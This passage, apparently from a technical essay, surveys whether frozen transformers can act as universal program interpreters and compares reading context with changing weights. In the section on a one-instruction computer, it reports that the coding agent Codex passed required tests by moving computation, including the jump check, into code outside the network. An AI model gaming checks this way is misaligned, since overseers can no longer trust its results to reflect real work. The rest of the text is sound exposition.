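| 2 | A, 0 | write 1, move right | 011 |
| 3 | A, 1 | write 0, move right | 010 |
| 4 | A, blank | stop | 010 |

Attention can look up the right rule. Each rule gets a key with a 1 in the slot for its state and a 1 in the slot for its symbol, and the current situation gets a query of the same form. The right rule then has a match q · k of 2, and every other rule has a match of at most 1. If the weights multiply all matches by 20, each wrong rule gets at most e⁻²⁰ times the attention of the right one, or about two billionths. The attention output is therefore almost exactly the action in the right rule.

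The model also has to work out which symbol is under the head. It can only add text at the end, so it never has an up-to-date copy of the tape. In the usual solution, described by Kolaitis and Sengupta, the model adds up all the head's moves so far to get its position, finds the latest record of a step at that position, and reads off the symbol written there. If there is no such record, it uses the original input.

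Now replace the table with this one:

- In state A, on 0: write 0, move right, stay in A.
- In state A, on 1: write 1, move right, switch to B.
- In state B, on 0: write 1, move right, stay in B.
- In state B, on 1: write 0, move right, switch to A.
- In either state, on a blank: stop.

The same weights now turn 101 into 110, writing a 1 wherever the number of 1s read so far is odd. The weights only find a rule, apply it and record the result, so nothing in the network is specific to flipping bits or to counting. The model could also write the second table itself and then follow it, which would be a very simple form of text-level self-reprogramming.

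### Interpreters that people have built

*Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, the hand-built design by Giannou and colleagues, applies this idea to something closer to a real computer. Its fixed layers supply the parts of a processor, such as conditional branches, function calls and a program counter that tracks the current line. A basic version needs only one instruction, which subtracts the number at one address from the number at another and jumps to a given line if the result is zero or less. cfoster0 mentioned this kind of one-instruction computer when arguing that universality requires very little.

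In this design, the last layer's activations go straight back into the first layer, so every position in the sequence can change on every loop, whereas a language model writing a chain of thought adds one token at a time and leaves the earlier ones alone. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), a looped transformer can do every deterministic computation that a chain of thought can do in the same number of rounds, and it can do more than a chain of thought when both are limited to about log n rounds. For example, ten loops are enough to combine a thousand rearrangements of the cups by repeatedly merging them in pairs, but ten tokens are too few to record a thousand steps.

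In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024), Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues designed a language for production systems, an older style of AI program made of rules of the form "if you see this pattern, do that". They also wrote compilers that turn programs in this language into exact transformer weights. They showed that the language is universal, so it can express a universal Turing machine, which runs any other Turing machine described in its input. A person can tell what every part of the resulting network does.

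Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Algorithm Emulation in Fixed-Weight Transformers*, proved that a much smaller network, with two attention layers, no feed-forward part and fixed weights, can carry out an algorithm whose parameters are given in the prompt. The parameters are arranged so that the right matches stand out sharply. The proof covers only algorithms that a single attention layer could carry out, including a step of gradient descent on a simple regression problem. The parameters are also supplied as specially constructed lists of numbers, so the theorem does not show that an English description would work.

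The most ambitious construction is from Christos Tzamos and colleagues at Percepta, an AI company. They built a computer inside a transformer that runs arbitrary C programs for millions of steps, according to Percepta's *Field Notes* (2026). They made it much faster by using attention heads with two-dimensional keys. Each key can be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper, and the query as a direction. The best match is the point furthest in that direction, which is always on the outer boundary of the points. Software that keeps the boundary points in order can find the best match by repeated halving, which takes about 20 comparisons for a million points instead of a million. Ordinary language models usually have keys of 64 numbers or more, so they cannot use this shortcut directly.

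Engineers have also put processors into language models that people already use. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) lists several projects based on Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models. QwenPU and Qwenputer compile a processor into the 4-billion-weight version, qwenGPU compiles a processor with several parallel lanes into a 2-billion-weight version, and qwenFS adds a file system. These projects are stronger evidence about today's models than a proof about an idealised network, because the weights have to work in the existing model's architecture and number format. But in each case a person or a compiler chose the weights that interpret programs.

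### Universality without training

In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans prove, without designing any weights, that language models are universal. Their proof uses a Lag system, a simple kind of computer from 1963. A Lag system holds a string of symbols. At each step it reads the first two symbols, adds the output of the rule for that pair to the end, and deletes the first symbol. If the string is "a b c d" and the rule for "a b" gives "e", the next string is "b c d e".

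They started from a known universal Turing machine with 15 states and 2 symbols, and compiled it into a Lag system with 249 symbols and 1,857 rules. A model that gets every rule right can run any program, provided that someone keeps feeding it the next two symbols and saving its answers. The researchers made the models deterministic, so a model that applies a rule correctly once will always do so. They could therefore prove universality by testing each rule once.

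They tried this with Llama 4, an open-weight model from Meta. Its system prompt, which is text placed before every input, contained the full set of rules. An automated search kept revising the prompt based on the rules the model got wrong, until the model got all 1,857 right. The researchers had done the same earlier with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, but Google retired that model, so outsiders could no longer check the result.

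They then repeated the experiment with networks whose weights were random and never trained. Such a network has never seen text and cannot follow a written rule, so they trained two small additional networks, one to choose a code for each symbol and one to translate codes back into symbols. The codes had to make the random network output the code for the right answer when given the codes for two symbols. They tried 30 random starting points for each of three designs: an attention network, a recurrent network and one that updates a small set of weights as it reads. When the codes were 64 numbers long, every run succeeded, some after only about 1,000 rounds of training.

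The program came from training the codebook, just as a computer's program comes from a programmer. The codebook has ample room for the whole rule table in encoded form. The table's 1,857 answers, each one of 249 possible symbols, take about 15,000 bits to write down, and the codebook has 250 entries of 64 numbers each, or 16,000 numbers. The random network still plays a part, because it is the only place where the two input symbols interact, and the same codes have to serve as both inputs and outputs.

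Lewandowski and colleagues similarly argue that a model is already universal before training, and that training makes it more programmable, meaning that it is easier to find a prompt that produces the behaviour someone wants. Finding such a prompt for the random network requires training a codebook, while a good language model may need only the instruction "flip each bit".

If a random network with suitable codes is universal, universality is very weak evidence of intelligence. It is also a poor guide to what a model will do in practice. Lewandowski and colleagues correctly infer that a failure to get some behaviour from a model is, in principle, a failure to find the right prompt, but that prompt may already contain the solution. For example, a universal machine can be prompted to print a proof of any provable theorem, because someone who already knows the proof can put it in the prompt.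 Self-reprogramming therefore depends on how easily the model can find useful instructions with only its task and training to help it.

### Context, precision and position

One objection to all these proofs is that a Turing machine has unlimited memory and a language model does not. Kolaitis and Sengupta treat the context length as unlimited, but note that real models have a fixed limit, such as 256,000 tokens. If the bit-flipping model wrote five tokens per step, it would fill that context after about 51,000 steps. A laptop's memory is also finite, but we still call it a general-purpose computer because the memory is large and its owner can add more. This reasoning applies to a language model only if something outside the model can store what doesn't fit in its context.

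In the Lag system, the surrounding software does that. The model needs space only for its rules and two symbols, while the software stores the string and moves along it from the front. Ordinary chat software doesn't work this way, though a scaffold that saves files is fairly similar. Only 14 of the 1,857 rules let the string grow. Each step deletes one symbol, and those 14 rules add two while the others add one. Without them, the system would have no more memory than its input provided.

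A more technical objection is that some early universality proofs required numbers with unlimited digits, which no machine has. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a 2026 result that reduces the requirement for the ordinary softmax attention described in the first section to about log n bits for a text of n tokens, or roughly 20 bits for a million tokens. Many models use 16-bit numbers in much of their arithmetic, so the gap between the theorem and practice is small but hasn't closed. A model with a fixed number of bits cannot spread its attention evenly over an ever longer text, because each token's share eventually rounds to zero. An interpreter mostly needs to pick out one rule or one record, which is easier.

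The constructions also differ from real models in how sharply they attend. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms With Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (2026) proves its results for idealised attention. In models with fixed precision, this attention picks the single best match, or the latest one if there is a tie, while in models with log n bits it averages over the tied matches. Softmax attention always gives a little weight to everything else. A stray weight of two billionths does no harm over a few hundred rules, but the stray weight from a weaker match over a very long context might. The proofs also assume a particular way of rescaling activations between layers, which Merrill and Sabharwal needed for their 2023 result. This assumption is now less of a problem, because two newer arrangements that developers use allow the same constructions without any special addition.

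Position encodings, the numbers that tell a transformer where each token is, can limit a construction even when its logic is right. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) describes a tiny hand-programmed transformer that evaluates Boolean circuits by passing information one cell to the right on each of ten trips through the same block. It represents position as an angle that increases by 30° per cell. To find the previous cell, the network rotates the current cell's angle back by 30° and looks for the best match, with all match scores multiplied by 200. A cell one place away from the target scores 200 × (1 − cos 30°), or about 27, lower than the target, so it gets less attention by a factor of about e²⁷, or hundreds of billions. But twelve steps of 30° make a full circle, so on a tape longer than twelve cells, the thirteenth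 cell would have the same angle as the first and the network could not distinguish them.

Smaller angles would allow a longer tape, but neighbouring cells would be closer together, and the network would need larger multipliers or more precise numbers to separate them. The existence proofs handle this by letting the number of bits grow with the input. A real network has a fixed number format and a position scheme that its developers tuned for certain lengths, so a proof that suitable weights exist for any length does not show that a particular model will keep working on texts longer than those it trained on.

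### Running cost and the search for weights

An interpreter can be correct and still be too slow to use. Producing one token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight, or about 8 billion for a model with 4 billion weights. A processor inside such a model that needs one token per instruction would use 8 billion operations to do an addition that the underlying chip could do in one. The Lag system is even slower, because returning to an earlier symbol can mean going around the entire string, which takes a thousand calls to the model if the string has a thousand symbols.

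The comparison is less damaging when the instructions are large. A program can also include a line like "Check whether this lemma still holds if the set is infinite", which no chip has an instruction for. Nearly all the computation in the forward passes then goes into the thinking itself, and very little into reading the line. The proofs use the smallest possible instructions because those are the easiest to reason about, so their running times are a poor guide to how long a model would take to follow a plan in English.

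Existence proofs are weak evidence about what training will produce. A compiled interpreter has to be right for every possible rule table, whereas a model in training can get a low average loss by handling common cases and failing on rare ones. If most tables in its training text flip bits, the model can learn to flip bits and ignore the table.

A few theorems do address learning. Malach (2024) proved in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors Are Universal Learners* that even very simple next-token predictors can learn to approximate any function that a Turing machine computes efficiently. They need training examples that show the intermediate steps, which turn one hard problem into many easy ones. Web text rarely shows all these steps, although developers can generate worked solutions in bulk. The theorem also does not show that a model trained on the steps of many programs will learn to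 run a new one from its description. Kolaitis and Sengupta say that a central challenge for the field is relating results about expressive power to the behaviour of real trained models. The most direct test of the interpreter claim is to train a transformer on some programs and then give it new ones.

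## Proofs and tests that compare reading context with changing weights

In the proofs about frozen models, the weights stay constant and the input varies. Other researchers have asked which change of weights would have the same effect as reading a given context. If such a change always exists, a frozen transformer already rewrites itself in a mathematical sense, and anyone who thinks an AGI must rewrite itself has to explain why this kind of rewriting is not enough.

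### Fast weights

Weights that change with the input are older than the transformer. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, trace the idea to proposals from 1981 and 1982. They say Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 networks were the first to learn by gradient descent how to make such changes quickly.

His design pairs two networks. Gradient descent trains the slow one, whose weights then stay fixed. For each input x, the slow network computes two lists of numbers, a and b, and uses them to rewrite the table F that serves as the other network's fast weights:

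F ← F + abᵀ

The entry in row i and column j of abᵀ is the i-th number in a times the j-th number in b. The fast network then outputs Fx. (The original also allows a nonlinear function around the sum.)

Linear attention, which is attention without the exponential, works in the same way. Each new token adds vkᵀ to the table M from the first section, so the value v corresponds to a and the key k to b. Schlag and colleagues show that the two designs are formally equivalent apart from normalisation. A model with linear attention can discard its earlier tokens and keep only M, whereas an ordinary transformer stores every key and value.

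A table of fixed size can hold only a limited number of entries without interference. Suppose each key has two numbers, and M holds the value 2 under the key (1, 0) and −1 under (0, 1). These keys are at right angles, so each returns its own value. Storing 4 under a third key, (0.6, 0.8), changes M to (2, −1) + 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.4, 2.2), and the key (1, 0) then returns 4.4 instead of 2. When keys have d numbers, at most d of them can be at right angles to one another, so with more than d entries, some will interfere.

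Schlag and colleagues therefore replaced plain addition with a correction:

M ← M + β(v − v̄)kᵀ

Here v̄ is the value M currently returns for the key k, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from its input. Suppose M returns 2 for the key (1, 0), and a new token gives that key the value 7. Plain addition makes M return 9 for that key, while the correction with β = 1 makes it return 7. The correction adds an error multiplied by an input, as gradient descent does when it updates the weights of a simple linear model.

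### One attention layer as one step of learning

Even plain linear attention can carry out a step of gradient descent on examples in the context, as von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues proved in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022). Suppose the context holds pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), and the task is to predict y for a new x with a linear rule w · x. Start from w = 0 and take half the sum of the squared errors as the loss:

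L = ½[(w · x₁ − y₁)² + … + (w · xₙ − yₙ)²]

At w = 0 the gradient of L is −(y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ), so one step of size η gives

w = η(y₁x₁ + … + yₙxₙ)

and the prediction for x is

w · x = η[y₁(x₁ · x) + … + yₙ(xₙ · x)]

Linear attention returns exactly this if the query is x, the keys are the xᵢ and the values are the ηyᵢ.

For example, let the input (1, 0) have target 2 and the input (0, 1) have target −1. With a step size of 1, gradient descent gives w = 2 × (1, 0) − 1 × (0, 1) = (2, −1). For the new input (3, 1) it predicts 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. Attention compares (3, 1) with the two keys, finds matches of 3 and 1, and returns 3 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 5. (Von Oswald and colleagues average the loss over the examples, so in their version the same step has size 2.)

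This case is easy because the two inputs are at right angles. If we add a third example that fits the same rule, (1, 1) with target 1, one step gives w = (3, 0) and a prediction of 9. A smaller step would shrink w but not correct its direction. The model needs more steps, and in this construction each step takes another layer.

This shows only that suitable weights exist. Von Oswald and colleagues tested whether training produces them by training a single linear attention layer on regression tasks. Each task had ten examples, inputs of ten numbers and a new random rule, so the layer could not rely on memorised answers. On 10,000 test tasks, its predictions agreed almost perfectly with those of one gradient step at the best step size. The trained weights matched the constructed ones after a correction for scale, and averaging the two sets of weights gave a network with the same loss. When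 inputs were larger than in training, the predictions of both the layer and the gradient step got worse in a similar way.

Trained networks with several layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps. They matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step, which corrects for the kind of overlap that caused the problem in the three-example case. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes a related method that rescales each direction before taking a step. But *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that trained transformers use a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. On the three examples above, a single exact second-order step turns (3, 0) into (2, −1) and predicts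 5.

Gradient descent found fixed weights that contain a learning procedure, which matters more for the interpreter claim than the name of the method. However, the networks trained only on regression, mostly with each input and its target packed into one token. When inputs and targets were in separate tokens, a two-layer network learned to copy each pair together in its first layer and take one gradient step in its second, but training took about ten times as long. Von Oswald and colleagues expect their account to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

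The result also fits Byrnes's view that context can imitate only a few learning steps. If each layer performs one step, a 96-layer model can perform at most 96 in a forward pass, and those steps train a small linear model inside the transformer, not the transformer itself.

### Context as a change to the next layer

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved something more general, which does not depend on linear attention or on regression. Consider one token in one block of a transformer. Let a be the attention layer's output when the token stands alone, and a + δ its output when the context is present. The next layer multiplies this by its weight table W. We want a change ΔW that gives the same result without the context:

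(W + ΔW)a = W(a + δ)

This holds if ΔW times a equals Wδ. As long as a is not zero, the smallest change that achieves this is

ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

where ‖a‖² means a · a. Multiplying ΔW by a gives (Wδ)(a · a)/‖a‖², which is Wδ, as required.

Suppose W has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the layer input a is (1, 0) and the context shift δ is (0, 1). With the context, the next layer receives (1, 1), and W turns it into (1 + 2, 3 + 4) = (3, 7). Without the context, the layer receives (1, 0), and we add ΔW to W. Wδ is (2, 4), so ΔW has rows (2, 0) and (4, 0). The patched table has rows (3, 2) and (7, 4), and it turns (1, 0) into the same output, (3, 7).

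ΔW has rank one, meaning it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. The patch still reproduces the context's full effect on one token exactly, but its low rank limits how many inputs it can serve. For example, another token might have layer input (0, 1) and context shift (1, 0). Its correct result is also (3, 7), but the patched table gives (2, 4), the same as the original W, so this token needs its own patch.

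The blocks of a full transformer also add each layer's input back to its output, so they need a second patch, a list of numbers added at the end. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the result to every token position and to later blocks. The weight patch still has rank one and differs from position to position.

No transformer computes the patch ΔW. Dherin and colleagues explain that the hardware performs an ordinary forward pass, and that the patch belongs to a different calculation with the same output. Calculating the patch also requires δ, which can only be found by first running attention over the context.

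Dherin and colleagues also show that as the context grows one token at a time, the successive patches can be written as steps of gradient descent. But they add that any series of changes can be written this way. For example, a weight that goes from 3 to 7 for any reason has taken a gradient descent step of size 1 on the loss −4w. The gradient form is therefore not evidence that the model is learning anything useful. Their theorem holds even for a network with random weights and for recurrent networks that learn poorly from context.

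Their experiments all used linear regression. In a ten-layer transformer, the patched model without context matched the original model with context, to about one part in a million, which confirms the algebra. They then compared the implied patches in a trained one-layer model with real fine-tuning, in which gradient descent updated the weights on the same examples. The patches and fine-tuning lowered the error in similar ways and changed the weights in similar directions. With attention, each further example changed the patch less and less. The identity also holds for a recurrent network of similar size, but its patches never settled down, so only the attention model learned stably from context.

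### Patches in real language models

*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extended the theorem to the architectures of current language models. The researchers tested it on two small versions of Google's open-weight model Gemma 3 and on the Falcon model. One prompt was a request for a Mars weather forecast from a slightly annoyed robot. For each new token, the researchers patched every layer to absorb the prompt and everything written so far, then ran the patched model without any context.

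With 32-bit numbers, the patched Gemma model chose the same token as the original every time. With a common 16-bit format, it agreed on 87.5% of tokens, because one of the patches divides by numbers that can be very small. A more stable version of that patch restored agreement to 100%. The theorem guarantees a match apart from rounding, so the experiment tested the arithmetic and could not show how the model learns. Goldwaser and colleagues say that their result does not imply that a transformer runs this learning algorithm.

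Using the same patch for every input is a harder test. Dherin and colleagues had tried this on regression. In *Transmuting prompts into weights*, Mazzawi and colleagues built such patches to reproduce the effect of instructions on the 1-billion-weight version of Gemma 3. They ran the model on a few sample inputs with and without the instruction, then solved for the single weight change that best reproduced the difference the instruction made. Ten samples were enough for the arithmetic tasks.

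| Task | Score with the instruction or data in context | Score with a fixed patch instead |
|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply three single digits | 100% | 100% |
| Translate French words into English | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Translate Spanish words into English | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Name a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Look up an entry in an invented 32-entry dictionary | 100% | 91% |

(The translation scores measure similarity of meaning, the others exact answers.)

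The patch did best where a short instruction only had to select a skill that the model already had. The dictionary was new information, and the patch learned it less robustly. When the researchers asked for the same entries in different words, accuracy fell from 91% to 42.7%. With a dictionary of only four entries, it fell from 100% to 83.3%. Mazzawi and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which better settings might reduce. Attention has an advantage here because it recomputes the effect of the context for each question, while a fixed patch has to serve all of them.

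Gradient updates can also reduce loss more than reading alone does. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) reports an experiment that updated models' weights by gradient descent as they went through a document. Models with ordinary softmax attention cut their loss by 5–20% and did better than full-context attention on the same text. If reading already had the same effect as fine-tuning, the extra updates should have gained little. Models that combine ordinary layers with linear attention gained less than 1%, according to the paper because their running state already does the adapting. This supports the comparison with fast weights, but only for models that carry such a state.

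### Similar scores from untrained networks

Much of the popular belief that language models learn by gradient descent as they read comes from *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022). Their claim, much stronger than von Oswald's, is that examples in the context affect a GPT model as fine-tuning it on those examples would. As evidence, they showed that reading the examples and fine-tuning on them changed the model's internal states in similar ways.

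*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with the same 1.3-billion-weight model. One measure was the cosine similarity between the changes in the attention layers' outputs, which is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. Dai and colleagues had first scaled every output to the same length. Deutch and colleagues showed that this scaling can make two random changes score 0.25, because both retain part of the same original output. They removed the scaling and added untrained networks as a baseline.

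The untrained network scored at least as high as the trained model on four of the five datasets in this comparison. On a set of film reviews, for example, the untrained network scored 0.18 and the trained one 0.17. An untrained network cannot learn from examples in its context, so its score should have been lower. The similarity therefore comes largely from the architecture and the measure, not from anything the model has learned.

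On the other measure, which compares changes in where the model attends, the trained model scored clearly higher than the untrained one on three of the five datasets (0.31 against 0.05 in one case) and roughly the same on the other two. The paper's summary that untrained models scored at least as well fits the results for attention outputs better than these.

Deutch and colleagues also object that a forward pass can't directly reproduce ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network. When a model reads examples, its tenth layer can depend only on the layers below, but in fine-tuning the update to that layer also depends on later layers, because the error signal travels back from the output. They tried a version of gradient descent in which each layer uses only the information available to it. The average similarity of attention outputs rose from 0.10 to 0.17, and that of attention patterns from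 0.27 to 0.34. These scores are still low, and they could not rule out irrelevant causes for the rise. They also used only one model and mostly sentiment-classification datasets.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, tested LLaMa-7B, a language model from Meta, and found that reading examples changed its outputs differently than training on them did. For instance, the order in which a language model reads examples affects its answer, whereas standard gradient descent adds up the contributions of all the examples before it takes a step, so their order makes no difference. Deutch and colleagues reply that order does matter if gradient descent takes the examples one at a time. But order makes no difference in von Oswald's one-layer construction either, so a real model must be doing something beyond adding up the examples' contributions.

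Shen and colleagues also point out that at the size of LLaMa-7B, more than 99.99% of the entries in von Oswald's key and query tables would be zero, which is far from what real models look like. This objection is weaker, because a network can do the same calculation with tables full of non-zero numbers if it represents its inputs in different coordinates. More usefully, they distinguish two hypotheses. The first is that there are transformer weights that carry out gradient descent on a given task, and the second is that the weights ordinary pretraining produces do so on every task. Von Oswald and colleagues have good evidence for the first in small networks, and Shen and colleagues regard the second as an open hypothesis.

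### Weights as stored examples

The comparison also works in the other direction. When gradient descent trains a linear layer, each training example adds an error signal multiplied by an input to the weights. Write W₀ for the starting weights, xᵢ for the inputs and eᵢ for the error signals multiplied by the step size. After training, the layer's output for a new input x is

Wx = W₀x + e₁(x₁ · x) + … + eₙ(xₙ · x)

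Apart from the first term, this is linear attention over the whole training set. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) uses this fact to show which training examples contributed to a network's answer.

So the weights (2, −1) in the regression example are both a rule for making predictions and a compressed record of two examples. Whether a quantity counts as data or as program depends partly on how someone writes out the calculation. For each token, reading the context has the same effect as changing the weights, which undermines any version of the necessity claim that rests only on the fact that a frozen model's weights do not change. But this equivalence gives little support to defenders of frozen models, because a network with random weights passes the same mathematical test and is not generally intelligent.

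Under either description, the patch disappears with the context. A scaffold can save the text and feed it back, but the model must then attend to it again for every token it writes. In a project that lasts months, a frozen model would have to rebuild the effect of its notes millions of times, while a retrained model would already have that effect in its weights.

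## Experiments that train transformers to run programs or learning algorithms

In 2026, two projects tested the interpreter claim directly by training small transformers on random programs and then running useful programs on them. Both succeeded, one after several failures, and the layout of the training data mattered a great deal in both.

### A language made for a transformer

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, trained a standard transformer with 10 layers and 59.5 million weights to run programs in MicroPy, a small programming language they designed. MicroPy can express any computation, but apart from procedure calls and variables it has only seven operations, such as choosing between two expressions, testing whether two objects are the same, and changing an object's attribute. None of the operations does arithmetic. A number is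 a chain of objects that each hold one bit, and to add two numbers, a programmer has to write a procedure that works along the chains.

The model's input contains the procedure definitions, the contents of memory and the current calculation. It outputs one small step of that calculation. Each step either looks something up, such as a variable's value, or replaces an expression with a simpler one. There are only a few kinds of step, so a model that learns them all can run any program that fits in its context.

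One of the test programs uses a procedure called "not", which returns false if its input p is true, and true otherwise. This table follows not(not(true)) in simplified notation.

| Step | Working text afterwards | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not(…), waiting for: not(true) | the model starts on the inner call |
| 2 | not(…), waiting for: p = true; if p then false, else true | it fetches the definition of "not" |
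| 3 | not(…), waiting for: p = true; if true then false, else true | it looks up p |
| 4 | not(false) | it picks "false", and the finished work disappears |
| 5 | p = false; if p then false, else true | it fetches the definition again |
| 6 | p = false; if false then false, else true | it looks up p |
| 7 | true | it picks "true", and the finished work disappears |

The real trace is longer because each expression has a numbered name that the model must look up, and because the model keeps a running list of changes to memory.

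A scaffold called PENCIL shortens the text as the model works. When the model completes a sub-task, it writes a closing marker after the answer. Ordinary software then deletes the working and leaves the answer as the model wrote it. In a normal chain of thought, the text grows with the number of steps, but with PENCIL it grows only with the amount that the program has to remember at one time. Without PENCIL, many of the test programs would have exceeded the model's 4,096-token context before they finished.

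The training programs were random and did nothing useful. One generator built whole programs with traces of at most 128 lines. Another chose a particular combination of nested, unfinished operations, built a program that would reach it, and kept only the step where it occurred. This way, the model also trained on situations that random programs rarely produce. Training took about a week on eight GPUs and covered about 500 billion tokens.

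Xu and colleagues then tested the model on 252 programs they had written themselves. These copied and flipped bits, added and multiplied numbers, and checked or solved small logic puzzles. The longest trace had 7,552 lines, about 60 times the training limit. The model got every token right in all 224,708 steps. Because the researchers always took the model's most probable token, a model that gets every separate step right would also complete the whole run correctly when working from its own output.

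So gradient descent can find fixed weights that execute a program given in the context, at least in a small language. But the 252 programs are six algorithms with inputs of different sizes. The nine addition programs, for example, cover numbers from 2 to 10 bits long. The factor of 60 refers to the length of the whole run, which PENCIL split into thousands of short steps similar to those in training. The longest input at any step of the tests was 2,197 tokens, well within the length used in training.

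A perfect score on a finite test also doesn't rule out rare mistakes. If the steps were independent, zero errors in 224,708 steps would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with an error rate of about one in 75,000. At that rate, running a program of a million steps, which a laptop finishes in a fraction of a second, would produce about a dozen errors on average.

Xu and colleagues list further limits. They trained the model only once, on the output of their own generators. Its fixed vocabulary restricts how many different names a program can use, and they did not try established languages such as Python. They also showed that gaps in the training data caused errors. With one thinner mix of programs, the model had to merge two lists of memory changes into a single list of 52 entries, longer than any it had written in training. The list looked right but had the wrong object in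 one entry. Another mix left out procedures that take no inputs. When a test program called one, the model made 7 wrong predictions over 3,544 steps, which was enough to make the run fail.

Both faults disappeared when the generators included such cases. A hand-written interpreter would treat an empty list of inputs like any other list, so the model had learned something less abstract than the rules of the language. The complete training mix worked because its designers knew the language well enough to predict the gaps, which nobody can do for everything a general intelligence might need to run.

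### A one-instruction computer

Dimitris Papailiopoulos (2026), in *Can You Train a Computer?*, used an even simpler language. Its only instruction, SUBLEQ, subtracts one memory cell from another and jumps if the result is zero or less. Useful programs combine many of these instructions. To add 3 to 4, a program can subtract 3 from a cell containing 0, leaving −3, and then subtract that cell from 4, leaving 7. Papailiopoulos had earlier helped design the hand-built looped transformer that uses the same instruction.

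A student of Papailiopoulos had earlier spent a couple of weeks trying and failing to train a transformer to carry out this instruction. Papailiopoulos later gave the job to two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Both first tried training a network on pairs of memory states from before and after an instruction, and both failed. Codex then passed the required tests by moving parts of the computation, including the check that decides whether to jump, into the ordinary code around the network. Claude Code set the weights by hand, which the task instructions allowed. A good score is therefore evidence of a trained interpreter only if someone has checked that the network does the computation and that its weights came from training.

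Papailiopoulos then steered Claude Code more closely. The early attempts used a separate token for each of about 65,000 possible values. At Papailiopoulos's suggestion, the agent switched to bytes, which need only 256 tokens. This was arguably the most important change. An instruction changes only 2 of the 33 tokens that describe the machine, so a network that copied its input would be about 94% accurate. To keep the network from settling for copying, the training software gave errors on the changed tokens 100 times as much weight.

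The network that finally worked has 6 layers and 4.9 million weights. It simulates a machine with 32 memory cells, each holding a number from −128 to 127, and carries out one instruction per forward pass. The memory can be in about 10⁷⁷ different states, far too many to memorise. Although the network had trained only on single instructions, it ran programs for Fibonacci numbers, multiplication, division and square roots correctly in more than 99.5% of about 800 tests. Its longest correct run took 61 steps, to find the square root of 100.

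Nearly all its errors were in copying cells that should have stayed the same. A run is correct only if every step is, so if each step is right with probability p, a run of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99.9% per step, that is 94% for 61 steps and 37% for 1,000. Larger numbers may also cause errors. Codex had attempted a machine whose values went up to about 8 million, and its network kept writing large values incorrectly.

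The failed attempts also used transformers, gradient descent and unlimited data, so whether training produces an interpreter can depend on choices such as how to split numbers into tokens. In both projects, people made those choices knowing exactly which machine they wanted, whereas the developers of a language model do not arrange web text to teach one particular instruction set.

### Learning from examples in the context

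In a looser version of the interpreter claim, the context contains examples or past experience instead of a program, and the fixed weights run a learning algorithm on them. In 2022 Garg and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on simple families of functions, such as linear rules. Given examples of a new linear rule, the frozen network predicted further values about as well as the standard least-squares method. However, such a network could specialise in the family of functions it was trained on.

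In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) trained networks on large collections of tasks, aiming for a learner that would work on many kinds of task. Depending on the size of the network, the number of tasks and the details of training, the networks became able to learn new tasks, memorised the training tasks, or learned nothing. Networks of the first two kinds may both do well on familiar tasks. The networks' ability to learn depended more on how much information they could hold while reading than on their number of weights. This fits Byrnes's worry that activations can replace only a limited amount of learning.

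Such a test is hard to run on a large language model because researchers can't easily tell how much its training text overlaps with the test. *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) avoids this problem by training a transformer on several small datasets from particular fields. A more radical solution is to use no human data. *Learning Universal Predictors* (Grau-Moya et al., 2024) trained networks on the output of random programs for a universal machine. Unlike the MicroPy model, these networks never saw the programs and had to predict the next symbol from the output so far. They therefore learned a rough version of Solomonoff induction, the idealised method that considers every possible program. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) also trained models on the results of random computation, and found that larger models were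 better at predicting real data they had never seen.

Most random programs produce uninteresting output. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, drew 164 million random programs from a universal programming language and found none that produced a Fibonacci or geometric sequence. So they trained a second transformer, the generator, to write programs for the first, the learner. Both began with random weights. In each round, the generator wrote programs, a simulated machine ran them, and the learner trained on the output.

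Cowsik and colleagues based the generator's reward on a comparison between the change that an output would make to the learner's weights and the direction in which those weights had recently been moving. Suppose the learner has two weights and has recently moved by (2, 0). An output with gradient (1, 0) then earns a reward of 2, and one with gradient (0, 1) earns nothing. (The real calculation also rescales each weight and ignores the sign.) Sequences that the learner has already mastered earn little because their gradients are close to zero. Random bytes, which would earn a high reward if the generator were rewarded for unpredictable output, also earn little because their gradients don't add up to movement in any consistent direction.

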